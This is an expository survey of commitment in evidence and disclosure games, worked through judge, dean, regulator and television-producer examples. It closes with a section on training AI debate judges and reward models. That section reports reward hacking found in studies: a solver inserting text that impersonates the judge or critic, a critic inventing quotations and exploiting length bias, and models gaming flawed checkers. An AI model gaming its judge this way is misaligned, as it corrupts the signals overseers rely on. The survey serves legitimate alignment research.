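A judge may also want to influence how much evidence an advocate collects. Suppose a prosecutor handles 100 suspects, of whom 50 are guilty. A quick investigation clears 40 of the 50 innocent suspects and costs the prosecutor the equivalent of 10 convictions. A thorough one clears all 50 and costs the equivalent of 20. The judge gains 1 from convicting a guilty suspect and loses 4 from convicting an innocent one, so conviction makes sense if guilt is at least 80% likely.

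| | Suspects not cleared | Chance that they are guilty | Prosecutor's payoff if they are convicted | Judge's payoff if they are convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60 | 83% | 60 − 10 = 50 | 50 − 4 × 10 = 10 |
| Thorough | 50 | 100% | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 |

Without commitment, the judge convicts after a quick investigation, so the prosecutor never does a thorough one. If the judge commits to convicting only when guilt is at least 90% likely, a quick investigation no longer helps the prosecutor, but a thorough one is still worth 30 to the prosecutor. The judge's payoff rises from 10 to 50. However, a judge shown a case with an 83% chance of guilt would want to relax the rule.

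Preusser analyses an advocate, such as a prosecutor, who can fine-tune the investigation. The prosecutor would clear only about three quarters of the innocent suspects, so that the remaining suspects are just likely enough to be guilty for the judge to convict them. The judge's expected gain from these convictions is essentially zero. Preusser proves that under mild conditions, an uncommitted judge does no better with the advocate than without. One sufficient condition is that more revealing investigations always cost more, however small the difference. As investigation becomes almost free, a committed judge's payoff approaches what the judge would get by choosing the investigation, while an uncommitted judge's payoff stays at zero.

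These results assume that the judge takes proof at face value, even when it is unexpected. When investigation is free, there is another equilibrium in which the judge disbelieves any proof that falls short of certainty, and this disbelief can substitute for committing in advance.

A strict rule can also discourage investigation altogether. If the prosecutor needed 55 convictions to make the thorough investigation worthwhile, winning 50 would not be enough. The judge could make up the difference by promising to convict one in ten of the suspects it clears. That would add five convictions, just enough to persuade the prosecutor. The judge's payoff would be 50 − 4 × 5 = 30, still above 10. Preusser finds that the best rule may have this form, but calls such commitment unrealistic for courts and recommends looking for other instruments. A reputation for being tough on overeager prosecutors is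 more plausible, and Preusser suggests that a judge may gain one through past rulings.

Preusser describes a related model by Migrow and Severinov in which the advocate can invest either in a project's quality or in a signal of its quality. The best committed rule in that model accepts weak evidence in the project's favour. A judge should therefore be strict to get more proof, but may need to be lenient to get the advocate to spend less effort on proof and more on the project.

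Two papers treat finding evidence and revealing it as separate steps. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who learns in secret and has limited ability to misreport. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender has discovered, so any gain from commitment would have to come from changing what the sender looks for. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition*, assume a principal who can commit and has one good to allocate. Under the best rule, the principal asks agents for costly evidence in sequence, and asks those with higher costs or less promising values later or not at all.

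### Rules that change conduct

Preusser's model also applies when the advocate affects the facts themselves. For example, a funding agency may want to approve a regional government's project if its value exceeds its cost, where the value depends on how the government invests beforehand. Preusser concludes that regulations should set the approval threshold above the cost. It may also be worth approving some projects that turn out badly to get the government to invest at all.

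Rewarding good results too generously can be harmful. In an example from Lipman's lectures, a manager secretly chooses between a project worth 4 for sure and one worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. The manager wants a high share price in the short run, and may get a chance to prove the result before the market learns it. If investors expect the safe project, the price is 4 when the manager shows nothing. A manager who takes the risky project can then prove a 6, or hide a 0 and keep the price at 4, so choosing the safe project can't be an equilibrium. Such incentives can cost a firm up to half of its potential value.

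Investors can't agree to ignore proof of a 6, but a board that sets the manager's pay can. If the board commits to paying the same whatever the manager shows, the manager no longer gains by gambling. Like the lender, the board promises to react less to evidence than is warranted.

Commitment may have no value even when the decision rule affects how the agent behaves. In an example from Hancart, a manager decides how much to invest in an employee's preferred task or in another one, and the employee can secretly train for whichever task suits his abilities. He is willing to train only if he gets the task he prefers, so his training stops abruptly when the manager switches him to the other. But at the switching point the manager is investing nothing in either task, so the lost training doesn't affect the manager's payoff. That payoff is therefore continuous in the rule, and commitment has no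 value.

Deterrence is different because a rule that deters everyone leaves the court no reason to enforce it. Suppose a factory saves 30 by dumping waste illegally, and the fine is 100. Inspectors find suspicious residue at 60% of factories that dump and at 10% of those that don't. If the court always fines factories where inspectors find residue, dumping raises the expected fine by 50, which is more than the 30 it saves, so no factory dumps. But then every factory before the court is innocent, and a court that cares only about reaching the right verdict would acquit them all.

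Without commitment, some factories must therefore dump in equilibrium, because the court would never fine anyone if none did. If the court requires guilt to be at least 50% likely, one factory in seven dumps. The court fines 60% of the factories with residue, which makes the expected fine exactly 30 higher for a factory that dumps than for one that doesn't. If the court requires guilt to be 80% likely, the share that dump rises to 40%, because residue is convincing enough only when more factories are guilty.

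A committed court could deter all dumping by fining the same 60% of factories with residue. It would then fine 6% of all factories, all of them innocent. The uncommitted court with the 80% standard wrongly fines 3.6%. Commitment is worthwhile here only if preventing the dumping matters more than the additional wrongful fines.

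## Do uncommitted judges reach the good outcome in practice?

A theorem that commitment has no value shows only that some equilibrium is as good for the judge as the best committed rule. People may end up in a different equilibrium. The television producer can achieve an error of 0.3 by inviting everyone who states a view. But in another equilibrium, all four types of candidate stay silent and the producer invites nobody, which gives an error of 0.4.

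To check that this is an equilibrium, consider how the producer responds to each message:

- Silence reveals nothing if everyone is silent. The chance that the candidate is welcome is still 0.4, so the producer rejects.
- A hawkish statement is an off-path message. It proves that the candidate is a hawk or a pretender, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine which is more likely. If the producer thinks a pretender is at least as likely as a hawk, rejecting is optimal.
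- After a dovish statement, the producer can reject for the same reason, with doves in place of hawks.

Since the producer rejects everyone, no candidate gains by speaking.

The producer's beliefs could plausibly arise from candidates' mistakes. Suppose every candidate has the same tiny chance of making each available statement by mistake. Hawkish statements would then come from hawks and pretenders in the ratio 0.2 to 0.3, so the speaker would be a genuine hawk with probability 0.4. Sequential equilibrium requires beliefs that such mistakes could produce, so it does not rule out the silent equilibrium.

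Every equilibrium of this game has an error of 0.3 or 0.4. For example, the producer cannot favour hawkish statements over dovish ones, because all the pretenders would then sound hawkish and the producer would want to reject them.

A producer in the silent equilibrium would gain 0.1 by committing to invite anyone who states a view. Announcing this policy without committing to it might be enough, because if candidates believe the announcement and the pretenders split fairly evenly between the two statements, the producer will want to follow it.

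### Disbelieving good evidence

Hart and colleagues give a similar example in their 2015 working paper, using a variant of the professor and the dean. Some professors now have both good and bad news and can show either or both:

| Professor's evidence | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Good news only | 0.20 | 102 |
| Good and bad news | 0.05 | 42 |
| None | 0.50 | 60 |
| Bad news only | 0.25 | 30 |

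In the better equilibrium, everyone with good news shows only the good news and earns 90, the average value of the two types who have it. Everyone else shows nothing and earns 50. The dean's expected loss is 294. In the worse equilibrium, nobody shows anything, the dean pays everyone 60, and the expected loss is 594.

The worse equilibrium requires the dean to pay no more than 60 for good news. The dean must therefore believe that a professor who unexpectedly shows good news is at least 70% likely to be hiding bad news, even though only a fifth of the professors with good news also have bad news. Hart and colleagues consider such a belief hard to justify, but the equilibrium passes all the standard tests game theorists use to rule out implausible beliefs.

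The silent courtroom that Jiang describes persists in the same way. The jury acquits the defendant no matter what the prosecutor presents, because it suspects that the prosecutor's full evidence is more favourable to the defendant than the evidence presented.

### A slight preference for the whole truth

Hart and colleagues proved their equivalence theorem for truth-leaning equilibria, which rule out this kind of disbelief. The first condition for such an equilibrium is that advocates show all their evidence when doing so loses them nothing. Hart and colleagues justify this by supposing that telling the whole truth has a tiny inherent advantage. The second condition is that the judge takes unexpected presentations at face value. They justify this by supposing a tiny probability that the whole truth comes out anyway, since an advocate might be honest or attach a document by mistake.

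The second condition alone eliminates the worse equilibrium in the example. The dean would take unexpected good news at face value and pay 102 for it, so professors with good news would show it.

The first condition matters when a presentation is already in use. Suppose professors with only good news are worth 97.5, and those with both kinds are worth 60. In one equilibrium, the professors with both kinds show only the good news and everyone else is silent. The dean pays 60 in either case, since the silent professors are also worth 60 on average. Good news is not unexpected here, so the second condition doesn't apply to it. But professors with only good news are indifferent between showing it and staying silent, so the first condition requires them to show it. The salary for good news then rises to 90, and the dean's expected loss falls from about 506 to 206.

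Together, the two conditions ensure that anyone who hides evidence receives a reward greater than they are worth. This is the first step in the proof of the equivalence theorem. A committed judge cannot gain by getting these types to reveal their evidence, because they would do so only for a reward at least as high. The judge would like to give some other types a higher reward, but those types are already showing all their evidence.

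Gieczewski and Titova reach the same outcome without assuming any preference for honesty. They rule out equilibria in which a group of types could all gain by changing their messages together. Except in special cases, this requirement selects the same outcome in evidence games as truth-leaning does, which is also the outcome under the best committed rule.

The same idea counts against the producer's silent equilibrium. Hawks, doves and pretenders would all gain if they started stating views at the same time, with the pretenders splitting evenly between hawkish and dovish views, and the producer understood what they were doing. But candidates who have never met may find it hard to coordinate this change.

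### When the judge has only a few decisions

Jiang's aviation example shows why a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist if the judge has finitely many decisions. In every equilibrium, the regulator rejects silent applicants. A manufacturer with proof of a fault therefore expects rejection whether or not it shows the proof, so truth-leaning requires it to show the proof. But if every such manufacturer did so, the regulator would approve silent applicants, and a manufacturer with proof of a fault would do better by hiding it.

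The problem disappears if the regulator gives each design a rating equal to the probability that it is good. Hiding the proof then raises the rating from 0 to 1/2, so manufacturers are no longer indifferent and all of them hide faults. This is a truth-leaning equilibrium.

Jiang fixes this by making the advocate slightly unsure of the judge's preferences. Suppose the regulator's payoff from approval includes a small random amount that only the regulator knows. A silent applicant then has at least a tiny chance of approval, and an applicant with a proven fault has a smaller one. Every manufacturer with proof of a fault therefore strictly prefers to hide it, so the regulator's belief after silence is 1/2. As the random amount shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches an equilibrium of the original game in which manufacturers hide all faults and the regulator rejects everyone. Jiang calls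 an equilibrium that can arise this way purifiable, and proves that one always exists.

Giving manufacturers a tiny bonus for honesty leads to a different outcome. A quarter of those with proof of a fault then hide it, which makes the regulator's belief after silence exactly 2/3. At that belief the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting, and it approves just enough silent applicants to offset the bonus. When rewards are continuous, such a bonus, combined with a tiny chance that the truth comes out anyway, selects the truth-leaning equilibria, but this equivalence fails when there are two decisions.

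The regulator gets 0 in all of these equilibria, so the choice between them here affects only how many faults come to light. The choice can matter more in a courtroom. A prosecutor who might otherwise withhold incriminating evidence has a reason to present all of it if she is slightly unsure how lenient the jury is, since more evidence raises the chance of conviction. Jiang's theorems concern the existence of purifiable equilibria and their relation to truth-leaning, but do not compare the judge's payoff in these equilibria with the payoff under commitment.

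### What happened in the laboratory

Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested the equivalence directly. One participant had evidence about the quality of their work and wanted as much pay as possible. They could show all, some or none of the evidence, but could not invent any. Another participant, the judge, set the pay and wanted it to match the true quality. Osun and Ozbay compared judges who set the pay after seeing what was shown with judges who committed in advance to an amount for everything they might be shown, including no evidence.

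Osun and Ozbay found that judges who committed to a decision rule evaluated advocates more accurately, and that advocates earned more overall. The theory instead predicts the same outcome whether or not judges commit. In either case, they should be unable to tell advocates with unfavourable evidence from those with none.

Osun and Ozbay explain their results by arguing that some people dislike lying and treat hiding bad evidence as a kind of lie. Such people may reveal bad evidence even if it lowers their reward, and a judge who can commit can design the rewards to take advantage of this. Osun and Ozbay prove that a model with advocates who dislike lying accounts for the results.

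In other experiments, people have also passed up money to avoid lying. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021) cites a meta-analysis by Abeler and colleagues of experiments in which people reported a number and earned more for reporting a higher one. On average, participants collected only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying.

### How aversion to lying makes commitment pay

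For example, suppose that in the original version of the dean's problem, with three types of professor, those with bad news dislike hiding it as much as losing k from their salary. They will then reveal it if silence pays at most k more. The argument against commitment assumed that they would reveal it only if silence paid no more at all.

When the discomfort of hiding bad news is k = 10, a dean who has not committed pays 30 for bad news and at least 50 for silence. Professors with bad news all hide it, because they gain at least 20 by doing so, which outweighs the discomfort. The dean's expected loss is 150, as before. If the dean instead commits to paying 43.3 for bad news and 53.3 for silence, professors with bad news are willing to reveal it, and the expected loss falls to 66.7.

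In general, the best committed salaries for silence and bad news differ by k, as long as k is no more than 30. The dean's loss is then (30 − k)²/6:

| Cost of hiding bad news, k | Dean's loss without commitment | Dean's loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | 150 | 66.7 |
| 25 | 75 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 25, 40% of professors with bad news hide it in the equilibrium without commitment, which brings the salary for silence to 55. At k = 30, everyone is honest even without commitment, so the judge again gains nothing by committing.

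The value of commitment therefore depends on how strong the preference for honesty is. When the preference is infinitesimal, as in a truth-leaning equilibrium, it can lead people to the judge's best equilibrium, and the judge then gains nothing by committing. When it is larger, but not large enough to make everyone honest, the judge can exploit it by committing. To do so, the dean has to overpay professors who reveal bad news and underpay those who stay silent, and would like to undo both once the professors have revealed what they know.

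The average salary in the example is 60 with or without commitment, so the example does not reproduce Osun and Ozbay's finding that advocates earned more overall. However, professors also benefit from no longer having to hide anything.

How much a judge can gain may depend on whether hiding evidence feels like lying. In an experiment in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), a staffer tried to tell expert workers from beginners. Beginners were 45 percentage points less likely to pose as experts when that required an explicit lie. In another design that required an explicit lie, the fall was 40 points, and the staffer's average payoff rose by $0.77 from $3.27. When the experimenters gave workers more options but still let them deceive without an explicit lie, deception fell by only 12 points, which was not statistically significant.

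The workers in that experiment made claims but did not present evidence, so it is only a conjecture that a judge in an evidence game would learn more by asking advocates to declare that they have withheld nothing.

### Judges who misread silence

The theorems also assume that an uncommitted judge draws the right conclusion from missing evidence. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, report experiments that bear on this indirectly, since the sender is the one who can commit. In theory, commitment makes verifiable messages less informative, because a committed sender can plan to stay vague, while unravelling would drive an uncommitted sender to reveal everything. It makes cheap talk more informative, because a committed sender's claims can be trusted. Subjects responded to commitment broadly as predicted, though some deviated from the theory. Unravelling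 relies on receivers being suspicious of silence, so the result suggests that they are somewhat suspicious, but it does not show that they are suspicious enough to draw the conclusion the theorems assume.

Experimental subjects have also played games based on Glazer and Rubinstein's models, in which a sender reports two numbers and the receiver sees proof of only one. Receivers did not earn significantly more when they chose which number to check than when the sender chose. In both versions, the best reply to how senders behaved was close to the optimal committed rule. A receiver who understood the senders would therefore have had little reason to abandon that rule, even though in theory this requires liars to choose among their lies in a particular way.

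A judge who misreads silence could gain from fixing a rule in advance even where the theorems say that commitment has no value. Suppose the dean's professors have no qualms about hiding bad news. If the dean pays y for silence, where y is at least 30, the expected loss is

150 + 0.75 (y − 50)².

A naive dean who assumes that silent professors have no evidence pays 60, for a loss of 225. A dean who is half as suspicious as necessary pays 55, for a loss of about 169. Too much suspicion can be worse than too little. A dean who assumes that every silent professor is hiding bad news pays 30, for a loss of 450.

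Committing to pay 50 would prevent all these mistakes. The rule would have to be binding, because the naive dean would see a silent professor and believe that 60 was the right salary.

The stakes are similar for the aviation regulator. If it assumes that silent manufacturers have no evidence, it expects to gain 1/4 from approving each one but loses 1/2 on average. Committing in advance to reject them would raise its payoff to 0.

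These gains follow from the payoffs in the examples, not from experiments. They depend on whoever writes the rule understanding silence better than the judge who applies it. The rule's writer might have records of past cases in which the hidden evidence later came to light, or time to work out what advocates would withhold. A naive dean who wrote the rule alone would commit to paying 60. Osun and Ozbay's experiment doesn't settle whether rules written in advance correct such mistakes, since they attribute the benefit of commitment to the advocates' aversion to lying.

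## Does training an AI judge amount to committing it?

In AI debate, language models argue about a question and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to train systems whose work people can't easily check. The hope is that one strong model will point out flaws in another's argument that the judge would have missed. Reinforcement learning then makes the debaters more likely to repeat the arguments that won. Training takes so many verdicts that the judge is usually a model.

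Once developers stop changing a judge model's weights, it responds to any given transcript in a fixed way, so the weights amount to a decision rule. Debaters learn this rule from their rewards, so they don't have to trust an announcement of it, and the judge can't abandon it after seeing the arguments. The judge is therefore committed in the sense of being bound, but whether it gets the highest payoff that commitment allows depends on how the developers chose the rule.

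### Three ways to train a judge

As before, V(f, s) is the judge's expected payoff when the judge follows rule f and the debaters argue according to s, and BR(f) is the set of the debaters' best replies to f. Real training only approximates a best reply, but the objectives are easier to compare if we ignore the difference.

| Judge | How developers choose the rule | What the debaters do |
|---|---|---|
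| Frozen | f₁ maximises V(f, s₀), where s₀ is how the debaters argue beforehand | They learn some s₁ in BR(f₁), while f₁ stays the same |
| Retrained | In each round k, fₖ₊₁ maximises V(f, sₖ) | They learn some sₖ₊₁ in BR(fₖ₊₁), and the next round begins |
| Foresighted | f maximises V(f, s), where s must be in BR(f) | They learn that s |

Only the foresighted judge's objective is V_C, the payoff from the best committed rule. The frozen judge is equally committed, but to a rule that suits arguments the debaters may soon stop making. The retrained judge is not committed to any rule. If its training converges, f and s are best replies to each other, as in an equilibrium without commitment.

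A frozen judge is also unlikely to carry out the promises and threats that can make commitment valuable, because training for accuracy teaches it to give each transcript the verdict most likely to be right. The foundation in the earlier example gained by refusing silent applicants who deserved a full grant, and this training would never teach a judge to do that.

Retraining can leave a threat in place, though, if nobody tests it. The safety inspector threatened to close both sites unless the company proved where the fault was. If the company always gives the proof, the new training data contain no examples of silence, so nothing corrects the inspector's response to it. But reinforcement learning involves trying different actions, and a few companies that tried silence would supply the missing data. The housing official's payments for unwelcome documents would disappear sooner, because the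 official makes them all the time and each one lowers the official's payoff.

### The television guest as a training run

A hypothetical example adapted from Glazer and Rubinstein's television guest can illustrate how these judges differ. As before, hawks and doves each have probability 0.2 and pretenders 0.3, and the best rule, which invites everyone who states a view, has an error of 0.3. But pretenders now learn from experience which statement gets them invited.

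Suppose all the pretenders sound dovish at first. A producer trained on these candidates invites those who sound hawkish and rejects those who sound dovish. The only errors are the rejected doves, so the error is 0.2. The pretenders then learn to sound hawkish and get invited, which raises the error to 0.5. The producer retrains and reverses the rule, which brings the error back to 0.2 until the pretenders switch again. If the producer and the pretenders keep taking turns, the error averages 0.35.

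| Producer | Error |
|---|---|
| Freezes the rule learned from dovish pretenders | 0.2 at first, then 0.5 |
| Retrains on the latest candidates | 0.2 and 0.5 in turn, 0.35 on average |
| Retrains on all candidates so far | Approaches 0.3 |
| Fixes the best rule | 0.3 |

Commitment can therefore matter during training even though it has no value in equilibrium. But freezing the wrong rule is worse than not freezing one. A producer who tested the frozen rule on the candidates it was trained on would measure an error of 0.2, which is lower than the best rule can sustain, but the error would then quickly rise to 0.5.

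Retraining on all the candidates so far works better because the old dovish pretenders balance the new hawkish ones, and the producer accepts both statements. If pretenders change what they say only when they gain by it, the upsets become rarer over time.

The average error also depends on how quickly each side adapts. If the producer retrains one round after the pretenders switch, and the pretenders switch only every n rounds, the average error is 0.2 + 0.3/n, which is lower than the best committed rule's error when n is above 3. If instead the pretenders adapt after one round and the producer retrains every n rounds, the average error is 0.5 − 0.3/n, which rises as the producer retrains less often.

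A quick producer can get the error below 0.3 only because the pretenders are short-sighted. If they foresaw the retraining, they would split evenly between hawkish and dovish statements and always be invited, which would return the error to 0.3.

### Who leads when both sides learn?

In strategic classification, people adapt their data to the algorithm that judges them, as when loan applicants sign up for credit cards to raise their credit scores. Most models assume that the decision-maker moves first. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that whichever side adapts less often leads, because its choice stays in place while the other side responds. They mention ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to make the platform's algorithm raise fares, then logged back on.

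Their results include a case in which both sides do better if the decision-maker follows. In a simple version, a lender predicts repayment as θx, where x is a score that applicants can all inflate by up to 2. True scores average 0 with variance 1, and the right weight on an uninflated score is 1. If everyone inflates by m, the lender's best weight is 1/(1 + m²):

| | Inflation m | Weight θ | Lender's extra loss | Applicants' gain, mθ |
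|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Applicants who lead inflate their scores less, because they know that a lender who retrains quickly will discount inflated scores. This is consistent with the result that committing cannot hurt. If neither side could commit, applicants would inflate by 2 and the weight would be 0.2, the same as when the lender leads. The lender's own commitment therefore adds nothing here, and the gain comes from the applicants' commitment. The example is also rather special, since all applicants inflate by the same amount, which a lender could subtract by adding a constant to the formula. Zrnic and colleagues find a similar pattern for logistic regression when only the applicants who ought to be rejected inflate their scores.

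They also analyse a way to find the best committed rule without knowing what the agents want. The decision-maker alters the rule slightly at random, waits for the agents to adapt, measures the loss and adjusts the rule accordingly. With d adjustable parameters and T rounds, the bound on the average shortfall is proportional to √d / T^(1/4), so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the agents are debaters, they must be trained afresh each round. This makes the method infeasible for tuning all the weights of a language model, but it might work for one or two settings, such as a limit on argument length.

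Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, study the order of moves in a setting closer to debate. A prover tries to get a verifier to answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and the verifier tries to be right. A protocol is reliable if some prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes" and none can convince it of a false one. Assuming that a reliable protocol exists, the outcome depends on who chooses a strategy first and when the problem becomes known:

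| Order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Verifier first, before the problem is known | Every equilibrium is a reliable protocol |
| Both at once, before the problem is known | Reliable protocols are equilibria, but so is ignoring the prover |
| Prover first, then verifier, then the problem | The prover does best by giving no information |
| Verifier chooses after seeing the problem | The verifier just picks the right answer and learns no protocol |

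Every equilibrium in which the verifier moves first is also an equilibrium when both players choose at once. So the value of commitment, in the sense used so far, is zero, but moving first rules out the bad equilibria.

In one task used by Anil and colleagues, a verifier must tell whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the sign, and the verifier learns to check that spot. Verifiers trained with purely cooperative provers were easy to deceive. Those trained in the adversarial game still worked after the researchers froze them and optimised the messages directly to fool them. Freezing did no harm because the verifiers' rule was already adapted to dishonest provers.

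*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies the idea to language models. The verifier again leads, and the prover is either helpful or "sneaky", meaning that it tries to pass off wrong solutions as correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) proves that valid protocols correspond to approximate equilibria in which the verifier leads, and extends this result to two provers. These theorems describe what a foresighted judge would aim for, but they don't guarantee that training will achieve it.

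When developers train chatbots on human preferences, the order of commitment is often reversed. A reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward for the language model. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes methods that treat the language model as the leader and the reward model as the follower, so the advocate commits rather than the judge.

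### Training against a frozen judge

If a frozen judge has a weakness, a model trained against it tends to learn to raise its reward by exploiting that weakness instead of doing the task better, which is known as reward hacking. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model that already exploited a flawed automatic checker in 56.2% of its responses continued training against that checker. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run sampled only 320 responses.

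In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether debate protects a frozen judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not given the correct answers. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In debate, the same model also played a critic who attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, while the critic's was the remaining share.

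In the baseline, the judge's votes became less and less related to the truth. The solver learned to insert text impersonating the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its responses by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge maintained its performance for much longer.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
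|---|---|
| Frozen judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Frozen judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy fell after its peak in the baseline and not with a critic. This matters most when nobody knows the right answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

The solver and critic showed no clear cycling, unlike the producer and the pretenders. Kenton and colleagues played each version of the solver against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and found that both improved at first, then levelled off. The judge's rule stayed fixed throughout, which may have helped prevent cycling, but the experiment had no retrained judge for comparison.

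The critic could also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem but stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. The researchers were, in effect, looking for a good committed rule by trial and error, because they saw how trained debaters responded to the game and then changed the word limit rather than the judge's weights.

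Other results on debate are mixed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had not done significantly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems without training the debaters. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models, but not for the other two, where the critic had no advantage that the judge could use. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

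### Frozen and retrained judges compared

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, made a direct comparison outside debate. They trained two small language models on mathematics problems with a reward model that sees the correct answer and scores each solution. One version of the reward model was frozen, and the other kept learning. They also tested a fixed program that compares final answers by rule. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems:

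| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Fixed rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the frozen reward model, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy collapsed, whereas with updates the reward stayed around 0.5. Yet the updated model's accuracy on a standard test of judging stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout training. Average accuracy on old examples therefore seems to be a poor measure of whether a judge can withstand a solver that is looking for its mistakes.

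The last row of the table complicates the case for updating, because the rule-based program never changed either and did almost as well as the updated reward model. It rejected many correct solutions because of their format, but 96% of those it accepted in a separate test were right, so there was little to exploit. The frozen reward model failed because its rule was a poor one to commit to.

*Cooper* is also only partly a case of retraining on the solver's current output. For each update, Hong and colleagues took a solution that the program had confirmed and had another model turn it into a wrong one. The reward model learned to score the original higher, so it never trained on the solver's own wrong solutions that had fooled it.

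Another comparison supports the same conclusion. In *V₁* (2026), a model learned both to write solutions and to compare them. It chose better solutions on every benchmark after practising on its own current output than after practising on solutions generated before training. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) had a model check its own answers without labels. When its sampled answers to a question mostly agreed, the method used the majority answer to train the verifier, and when they disagreed, the verifier chose among them. The method did better than the best competing methods across six benchmarks, but that result doesn't show how much the updates to the verifier contributed.

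Repeated retraining also has limits. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences on a language model's latest responses, retraining the reward model and training the language model again. A much larger reward model stood in for human raters. The gap between the reward and true quality narrowed, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth. Keeping the data from every round worked better than using only the latest round's, as it did for the television producer.

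Wolf and colleagues also got the best results by restarting the language model from its original state in each round. When they continued from the previous round's model instead, a model that had learned to exploit the reward often failed to recover, even though the reward model had improved.

### When the advocate trains the judge

A retrained judge learns from whatever the advocates produce, so the advocates can influence its next rule. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a game in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. A foresighted language model would maximise

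current reward + the effect of its output on future rewards, through retraining.

Standard training ignores the second term. Suppose the reward model gives 8 points to a response worth only 5. Standard training makes such responses more common. A language model with foresight would produce fewer of them, because retraining the reward model will lower their score. Loan applicants show the same restraint when they lead.

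In an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, Gauthier and colleagues added an approximate version of the missing term. A separate model compared responses to 817 questions and rated the corrected model's response better in 440 cases, the standard model's better in 256, and the rest as ties. But this correction used the true preferences, which developers don't normally have. A version that estimated the error from changes in the reward model's scores won by only 242 to 201.

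However, foresight does not necessarily make a model more honest. The second term also favours responses that would make the retrained reward model give higher scores in general, deserved or not. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the correction works well under their assumptions, one of which is that the reward model has a unique best fit to any data. They acknowledge that this last assumption doesn't hold for large neural networks.

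The influence can be even more direct when the same weights both generate and judge responses. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model checks its own responses against a list of criteria. Training it as a verifier on labelled examples did not fully prevent inflated rewards, because an update that makes the verifier approve more often also raises the generator's reward. The method therefore adds a penalty for approving responses that fail a criterion.

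### Do the theorems apply to AI debate?

Some features of debate training fit the accept-or-reject model well. The judge has two verdicts, and the solver's reward is the chance of a favourable one, whether or not its answer is right. Its preferences as a debater are therefore type-independent. Instructions seem to matter little. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, and after training they solved problems about as accurately as the others. A critic told to confirm correct solutions ended up attacking them because that earned the reward. But these instructions were only prompts, and a goal acquired during training might be harder for the reward to override.

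Whether arguments count as verifiable evidence depends on the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a type of experiment in which debaters argue about a story the judge has not read and can show the judge certified quotations from it. A certified quotation is evidence, because no debater can produce one that isn't in the story. The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had no such certificates. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them, even though it could see the solution and could in principle have checked. A judge who doesn't check can't tell a false quotation from a real one, so every type can send the message.

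Mathematical proofs come closer to the ideal. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a prover as checkable if some verifier always accepts its correct answers and no adversarial proof can fool that verifier. Such a verifier may be hard to find for long arguments. A debater can break a problem into many steps, one of them wrong, without either side being able to tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this by having the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be right instead of finding the mistake. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game and found that the rewards followed the theory closely but the incentives did not work as intended.

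The theorems also require a judge who draws conclusions from what advocates leave out. If the judge is frozen while the advocates keep training, its conclusions may no longer fit how they behave. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic often conceded early in training, so an objection was a sign that something was wrong. By the end, the critic objected to nearly everything, so an objection alone was little evidence of a problem. Retraining could teach a judge to adjust for this. There appears to be no direct test of whether language-model judges draw such inferences from a debater's silence.

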